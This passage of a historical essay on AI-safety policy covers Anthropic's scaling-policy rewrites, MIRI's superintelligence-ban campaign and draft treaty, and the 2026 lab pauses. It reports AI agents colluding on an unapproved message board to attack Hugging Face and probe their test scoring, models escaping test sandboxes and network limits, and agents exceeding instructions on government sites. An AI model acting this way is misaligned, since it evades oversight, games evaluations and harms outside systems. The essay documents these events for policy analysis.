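Competition also changed Anthropic's policy. A footnote in its October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to lower its standards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. If it lowered its standards, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025.

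Smaller changes followed. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching it. On May 14 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its level 3 security had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards. The company said the dangers at that level didn't call for protection against such insiders, but the timing made it look as though Anthropic had lowered the standard to meet it.

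The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the general promise to pause with narrower ones:

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | What it said about less careful rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | It would "pause the scaling" whenever its safeguards fell behind | They were no excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | It would "pause training" until the required security was ready | It might lower its own safeguards |
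| February 2026 | It would delay if it had a clear lead, or if its safeguards fell short of those of competitors who all had strong ones | It "cannot commit" to following its recommendations for the industry alone |
| July 2026 | As in February, and it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in February |

The February promises to delay apply only to models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic promised to use any lead it had to delay such a model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. But a company rarely has clear evidence of what its rivals are about to do, so Anthropic could easily conclude that the condition wasn't met.

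Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that it couldn't tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with human volunteers were inconclusive and took so long that better models appeared before they finished. The second reason was that governments had acted slowly and now cared more about growth and competitiveness. The third was that a company couldn't meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

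Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he said the old policy had also distorted the company's judgement. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and protecting such models from states could have meant pausing for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models hadn't crossed the thresholds, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

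There is some evidence of the problem he described. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do all the work of the company's most junior researchers, an ability that would have triggered further requirements. But it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and more subjective.

A pause would also have been extremely expensive by then. Anthropic had raised $30 billion on February 12 at a valuation of $380 billion, and its sales were running at about $14 billion a year. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". That reason is both commercial and safety-related, and the two are hard to separate. Still, Anthropic was willing to risk its government contracts in the same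 week, when it refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky said that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies, and he wished the first version hadn't so strongly implied a commitment to pause unilaterally. Critics answered that Anthropic's staff had encouraged that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an earlier exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the person obviously hadn't read it. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from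 state hackers.

Habryka thought Anthropic's old policy was unworkable and that the company should never have published it. He didn't want Anthropic to keep the promise for its own sake, but he thought people who break promises should still be held accountable. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had to act on it, but warned that a company could excuse almost anything by pointing to less careful rivals.

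Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), were critical at first but came to see the change more favourably. They note that the promise had been conditional since the 2024 footnote, and say they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They value the new reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, due every three to six months, although Anthropic still largely judges itself. But they regret losing the signal that a pause would send. Governments would pay attention if a leading company stopped selling its best product because it was too dangerous, but they might ignore a report of unacceptable risk if the company carried on.

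The critics are right that Anthropic broke a promise, at least as its own staff had explained that promise to people who relied on it. This doesn't mean that a pause by Anthropic alone would have made anyone safer. The policy also did some good. Under it, Anthropic built filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which Karnofsky believes would otherwise have been weaker, and eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks. But those benefits came from safeguards that Anthropic could add while still releasing models. The policy never led Anthropic to announce a pause, so nobody found out whether the company would have accepted one.

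### Leaving to automate the economy

Anthropic's leaders wouldn't promise to stop alone, but they still wanted time for safety. Some people who had worked alongside the risk communities, however, came to think AI should arrive sooner. In April 2025 three researchers from Epoch AI, a forecasting group that relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's money, announced a start-up called Mechanize. It builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise whole jobs and get feedback. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports that the company's goal is "to fully automate work", starting with software development.

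In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) put the market for automating work at $18 trillion a year in American wages and about $60 trillion worldwide. They expected full automation to bring abundance and much higher living standards, and wanted to achieve this "as soon as possible". They later argued that technology largely follows its own course, so people can choose how soon to automate the economy but not whether to.

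Their forecasts help explain why they weren't more afraid. On the day of the announcement, Besiroglu and Erdil argued on a podcast that AI able to do all human work was probably decades away. They doubted that AI research alone could cause a sudden intelligence explosion, because progress would also need more chips, data and real-world experience. On that view, society would have time to notice problems and fix them. Someone who expected Aschenbrenner's timetable would have far more reason to object to speeding up AI progress.

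Many former allies were furious. Fortune quotes Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, telling Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." Another critic took the move as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding into capabilities work. The founders had measured AI progress for people worried about it, so they knew what the models lacked. Their first product is also hard to reconcile with their forecast, because better training for coding agents speeds up AI research itself, the kind of automation most likely to cause the explosion they doubted.

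The argument that full automation is inevitable doesn't answer these critics. The timing still matters to anyone who thinks safety research needs more years, and Mechanize's purpose was to make automation come sooner.

### Bostrom counts only the living

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gave people who wanted speed a more careful argument. His earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" had counted possible future lives, which made almost any delay worthwhile if it improved safety. Here he asked what would be best for people who already exist. He compared building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is old age and disease.

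His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At that death rate, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

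(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent figure leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower, so it doesn't show that people should accept a risk that high. Bostrom's later models include that option, along with discounting and the possibility that a person's thousandth year is worth less than their fiftieth. He found that even high risks were often worth taking, but that under many assumptions the best plan was to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

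A rough calculation explains the pause. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and they would miss the long lives that superintelligence could bring. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by more than 0.6 percentage points (0.75 percent of the 80 percent chance of success). Suppose safety research becomes much more productive once people have the system to study. If successive years of work cut the risk from 20 percent to 15, 12, 11 and then 10.5, waiting is worthwhile for the first three years but not the fourth. Waiting before anyone has such a system is harder to justify unless it lowers the risk just as fast.

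Readers objected more to the premises than to the arithmetic. One complained that Bostrom was giving a justification to the few people who would accept a deal that killed 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live longer. That misreads the 97 percent, which is the chance that everyone dies, not the share of people who would die. The better objection behind this complaint is that a surgical patient chooses the risk, while here a few companies would choose it for eight billion people. Many of those people would also refuse to risk their children's lives, or humanity's future, for a chance of living to 1,400.

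In the discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, although it assumed away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he didn't endorse an ethics that counts only existing people, but that this approach might be one part of a more plausible view. He had also planned to analyse what timing would be best for humanity's long-term survival, but left that out because the paper was getting too long. So the paper doesn't show that he abandoned his 2003 position. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still read it as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he called abhorrent in present circumstances.

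Bostrom's preferred plan would also be hard to carry out. Developers would race to build the most valuable technology ever made, then wait while their rivals caught up. A company could do that only if it had a long lead or an agreement that bound its rivals, and by mid-2026 no company had either.

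## 2024 to 2026: The campaign to ban superintelligence

MIRI wanted the world to stop much earlier than Bostrom proposed, before anyone had built a superintelligence. It still wanted humanity to build one eventually, and wrote in the strategy it published in January 2024 that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if that never happened. Its view of how to get there had changed since 2000. In the early 2000s, its founder stopped believing that intelligence brings goodness. By 2020, its leaders had lost hope in their own research, and in 2023 they came to think that governments might listen.

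### Why MIRI put politics ahead of research

MIRI had long thought a worldwide halt would be so hard to arrange that alignment research was more promising, even though that research had produced little. It reversed this view for two reasons. First, GPT-4 was more impressive than some MIRI researchers had expected, which left less time for research. In an autumn 2023 poll, their median forecast was that general AI was nine years away. Second, outsiders took the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky's article was the most-visited page on TIME's website for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

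MIRI said that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of looked worse.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy. She argued that the institute was better at research than at publicity, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and lab leaders would achieve more over the next few years than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence of how hard the problem was. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed they didn't need it. The objection is a fair criticism of MIRI's confidence, but it doesn't help much with timing, since nobody can predict when a breakthrough like Einstein's will come.

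In May 2024, MIRI (2024) set out its campaign strategy. It wanted the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it rejected advice to be more diplomatic. It said that many people at other organisations privately agreed with it but expressed a milder view in public. It also feared that ordinary political bargaining would make a ban too weak to be useful. As a smaller request, it asked governments and labs to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt development if they later decided to.

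Money doesn't seem to have driven the change. MIRI had about two years of reserves and hadn't run a fundraiser since 2019, and MIRI (2024) warned in December that it didn't know how many of its old donors would fund the new work. Its 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, a little over half its target. Then Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The large gifts came after MIRI had changed its strategy, though they now give it a reason to keep the new one.

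### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Developers grow AIs instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can read an AI's goals from those numbers or write in new ones.
2. The goals that result will fit the training only loosely. Evolution rewarded ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories.
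3. Very few goals are best served by keeping people alive and well. An AI with almost any other goal could use the resources people depend on, and would have a reason to stop them building a rival.
4. A superintelligence that wanted to take over would succeed.
5. People wouldn't get a second try.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". On this view, no country can protect itself just by choosing not to build superintelligence.

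The book reached number seven on The New York Times nonfiction list. Its endorsers included Yoshua Bengio, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Guardian's reviewer, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Nate Soares*, found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". MIRI (2025) reported that reviewers were polarised and that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking.

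The most contested steps are the second and third. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, objected that an AI whose goals are slightly wrong needn't want to kill anyone. He also thought evolution was a poor comparison because developers, unlike evolution, can test an AI in many situations and correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their fifth step that all those tests happen while an AI is too weak to overpower people, and its good behaviour may not continue once it is strong enough. They say this holds even if AI improves gradually, because at some point it still goes from being too weak to being strong enough.

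*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, criticizes the book for relying on analogies and offering almost no empirical research on what AIs want. It also argues that it is hard to say what observation could count against the book's theory, since misbehavior by today's models would confirm it and good behavior could be explained by the models being too weak to do otherwise. The book answers this kind of complaint by arguing that some outcomes are easier to predict than the route to them. For example, we can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go.

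That reasoning works for ice because people have often watched it melt, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. Researchers have seen models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, which supports the first two steps but is much weaker evidence for the third. The book makes a good case that developers can't be confident of controlling a superintelligence, but a weaker case that death is nearly certain.

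A ban may be justified even if extinction is not nearly certain, though. MIRI's policy researchers argue that a 10 percent chance of extinction would be enough, and many experts estimate the risk at around that level. But Bostrom calculates that, for people already alive, a 10 percent risk is well worth taking if the alternative is never building superintelligence. At that level of risk, the case for a ban depends on caring about future generations, believing that a few companies have no right to gamble with everyone's lives, or expecting the risk to fall during the delay.

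### Fifty thousand signatures for a prohibition

A month after the book, on October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

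In 2023 the same institute had asked for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The new demand had no end date, but it was narrower. A note beneath it described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so a company could sign the statement and keep training better models. The second condition was also a new kind of requirement, because it gave the public a veto even if every scientist was satisfied. The statement did not say who would judge either condition or how to tell which training runs to forbid.

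The signatories had changed too. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited living scientists. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Bannon, and The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban* listed a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a Vatican adviser and several researchers based in China. Hinton, who had declined to sign the pause letter in 2023, signed this time. But the campaign lost earlier signatories who could have stopped a training run themselves. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, and Musk had signed the pause letter, but none of them signed the call for a ban.

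Polling suggests that many people would support a ban on superintelligence without sharing MIRI's reason for one, the risk of extinction. Figures that a commenter posted under *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) show 64 percent opposed to developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5 percent in favour of fast, unregulated development. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, which found that people rank extinction lowest among their worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships.

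MIRI launched a daily news channel (*Announcing*, 2026) that covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as the risk of human extinction, hoping to reach readers who have never thought about that risk.

### What a ban would involve

A prohibition needs rules that inspectors can check. Four members of MIRI's governance team drafted some: Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limited the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

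- Above 10^24 operations, no one may train a new model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times that.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers must submit their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train freely.
- For models that already exist, further training may use at most 10^23 operations.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a facility open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models. The draft exempts smaller clusters because even 16 H100s, which perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed, would take two years to reach the prohibited threshold,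 though they would reach the monitoring threshold in a week.

Limits on computing would fail if AI methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100 times the permitted amount today would fit under the limit in a little over four years, and dangerous training would eventually be possible on home computers. So the draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, and governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and rewards for whistleblowers. MIRI, which had kept its own ideas private in 2018, was now proposing that states ban other people's research.

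The United States and China would run the agreement together, each with a veto. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. That last step is a more tactfully worded version of Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal to bomb rogue data centres. Gathering chips in known places would make them easier to disable.

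MIRI's draft treaty acknowledges that a halt, which might last for decades, would deprive the world of useful AI, end America's lead, and hurt industry and financial markets, and that inspections could leak secrets. It also accepts that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, much as Nora Belrose had feared. It answers that without an agreement, one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. That should worry readers who think alignment is feasible, but MIRI thinks nobody would control a superintelligence, so this defense of the treaty relies on a danger MIRI doesn't really expect.

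The plan is probably less adequate now than it was in late 2025. The team thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that once models could do much of AI research themselves, inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. If Amodei is right that AI itself has driven much of the progress since mid-2026, a treaty signed now would need those more intrusive controls.

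### Plan A, a slower road to the same place

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a rival proposal in the form of a story. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group called the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who in 2022 had listed the reasons for leaving AI companies alone, promoted it in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten.

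Both plans depend on chip inspections and a deal between the same two governments. MIRI would freeze general AI at or below its 2025 level and restrict research, whereas Plan A would let capabilities keep rising under joint supervision, with researchers working in the open and more companies and countries catching up with the leaders. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Even under Plan A's slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

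The choice between them depends largely on whether people can tell when to stop. Plan A gives safety researchers better models to study and gives governments something to gain from signing. But each step up requires somebody to judge that the next model is safe, which MIRI's team says nobody can do in advance. A freeze avoids that judgement, but it requires maintaining an unpopular policy for decades while the temptation to cheat grows.

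The two groups treat this as a disagreement among allies. Kokotajlo commented on MIRI's draft before it came out. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), Lifland welcomed several of Amodei's proposals but thought they didn't go far enough. He called MIRI's draft "Plan S" and named it, along with Plan A, as a deal worth negotiating.

### The demand reaches Congress

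MIRI's researchers had been briefing officials since 2023, and in November 2025 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont drafted the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. On September 3 he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas sought to ban superintelligence itself. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

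Their bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements. OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison. Sanders said company leaders admit they don't fully understand the technology. Common Dreams linked the bill to recent incidents in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped human control.

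Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* goes further than the campaigners did in two ways. It defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", whereas the October statement required it to beat all humans at nearly everything. Read literally, the bill's definition might already cover models on sale. The bill also makes the ban permanent, with no conditions for lifting it, while MIRI and the October signatories both left room for building superintelligence one day.

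An American ban would be difficult to pass and would bind only one country. MIRI's team estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American halt. MIRI has since compiled Chinese officials' statements in favour of international AI governance, going back to 2017, as evidence that Beijing would negotiate. Such statements are easy to make, and a much better test of whether either government is serious would be whether the two let inspectors into each other's data centres.

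## July to December 2026: The heads of the leading labs endorse slowing down

MIRI and its allies asked governments for a ban, but *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees who build frontier models, made a milder request. It asked the US to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Their reason was that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Some signatories were blunter in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that nobody would leave unilaterally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to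 coordinate now rather than wait for the government. Amodei and the chief scientist of Meta AI also signed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The same month, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, rather than to steal the answers.

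Models had cheated on tests before, but this time hundreds of copies worked together to attack a target unrelated to their task. OpenAI halted development of its latest models after disclosing the attack, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

Other companies had similar but less serious incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three in which Claude models had reached real systems outside the test, as the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The two affected companies hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused training it considered non-essential. Models from Google and Meta also got out of their test environments that summer, according to Johnson's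 *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed a slowdown the same day. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his position.

The first was the speed-up since mid-2026, which he attributed mainly to recursive self-improvement. METR later found evidence of this at his own company, Anthropic. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If that estimate is right, Anthropic could halve its speed and still improve its models as fast as it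 did in late 2025.

The second reason was the attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet by hijacking other people's computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR's findings partly support this. They show that large numbers of agents can coordinate without permission, but not how soon such agents could do damage on that scale. Amodei's forecast runs to September 2027, so people can check it then.

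He used the bacteria comparison to explain why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He now thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a reasonable account of why alignment experiments are more useful now, but it leaves out other things people could have done in 2023, such as writing laws and developing ways to inspect training runs. The July signatories, including Amodei, complained that the world still lacked such tools. Amodei also counts time for public debate among the benefits of pacing, and that debate didn't require better models.

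Amodei still rejects a general halt. In November he gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are too great to give up, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He has a personal reason to care about the harm delay can do, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

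His September plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei warned that some useful agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
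3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while keeping export controls on chips.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The plan partly answers Hassabis's 2023 objections that nobody could monitor a pause and that China wouldn't join one. It also includes a policy for using a lead, which Amodei's earlier case for export controls had lacked.

### OpenAI stops a second time

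On September 20, an OpenAI agent got around the network restrictions of its test environment. OpenAI had strengthened its test security after the Hugging Face attack, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements weren't enough. On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had paused the training and testing of its newest models, as well as any internal use in which they could operate other software. ChatGPT and the service it sells to developers kept running.

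OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. That was better than in July, but the agent escaped even though the training process already penalised this kind of escape. OpenAI decided to abandon the training run and start a new one with more alignment measures.

OpenAI was also reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon reports that in one incident, agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would restart training only when it was confident in its new safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

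These pauses differed from what campaigners had been asking for. OpenAI stopped because something had gone wrong, and it planned to continue once it had fixed the problem. Still, it had paused twice in three months, while no leading lab paused in response to the 2023 pause letter.

### Two essays on November 30

Amodei published his second essay on November 30, and Altman and Greg Brockman published theirs later the same day. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, raising $81 billion, the most any company had ever raised in an initial public offering.

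In the essay, Amodei said Anthropic would delay its next round of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. Anthropic had also held back some new models from sale because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from model-building teams to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

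Amodei also outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could block the training or release of models whose safeguards hadn't kept up with their capabilities. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Both positions are hard to reconcile with the charge that he wants rules written to suit Anthropic.

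Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

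Their argument for limits goes further than Amodei's. They thought even a perfectly aligned AI might be dangerous, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A perfectly aligned AI would presumably help people stay in control if they wanted to. But people who couldn't understand an AI couldn't tell whether it was aligned or only seemed to be, which is a good reason for a limit based on what humans can still monitor.

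In early 2015, before he decided that founding a lab should come first, Altman asked governments to oversee AI developers. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. He has returned to roughly his original position, though he now heads a company that such rules would restrict.

### What the measures cost, and who can check them

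| Measure | What the company gives up | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators | Some secrecy, and control over bad news | The evaluators, who can tell the public only what they are free to publish |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | At least six weeks on its next model | Evaluators inside the company |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Two weeks of faster research per model | Evaluators, if they can see what staff use it for |
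| Anthropic moves staff to safety and security | The capabilities work they would have done | Mostly Anthropic's word |
| OpenAI pauses training twice | Time, though ChatGPT kept earning money | Mostly OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI proposes shared limits | Nothing until somebody sets a number | Nobody named so far |

Anthropic's evaluators include METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR reported that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, which is a good sign of METR's independence because a company that presents itself as cautious had little to gain from that news. But the evaluators work at Anthropic's invitation, and no law yet prevents the company from ending their access.

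The pre-training delay is harder to judge. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a footnote, he conceded that smaller-scale research was continuing and would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked how outsiders could tell a real delay from an ordinary gap between training runs, which a lab might use to keep working on models it had already pre-trained. Someone replied that the claim was so public that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. That is some protection, but evaluators with access to the company's schedules would be better.

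Even if the delay is real, it may do little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated with their forecasting model that it would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they thought this was a slight underestimate. This doesn't contradict Amodei, because customers may get the next model six weeks late while researchers keep finding better methods, which they can use as soon as training starts.

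The 14-day wait could matter more, because it acts on recursive self-improvement directly. Suppose that the research needed for the next model would take 100 days with the old model's help, and that the new model makes research *g* times as fast. With no wait, the work takes 100/*g* days. If researchers must use the old model for the first *w* days, the work takes longer by

*w* × (1 − 1/*g*).

With invented but plausible numbers, the next model then arrives this much later:

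| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

A waiting period has the most effect when AI is speeding up research the most, which is when a slowdown would be most valuable. It also applies again to every new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept in force throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very uncertain forecasts, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

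Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment. The wait applies only when a model advances the frontier, and only to research meant to improve capabilities, so staff could use a new model for safety research at once. The long argument over human feedback showed that it can be very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, so an evaluator would have to make many debatable judgements.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading isn't enough to explain the rise, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks. But Anthropic's owners lost nothing on paper that day, so the delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it would have been if the share price had fallen.

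### Employees who doubt their own models

Six days before the two essays appeared, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

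The report doesn't show how many employees hold these views, but it is consistent with what the companies have done and said. Anthropic had already limited its staff's use of one model. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

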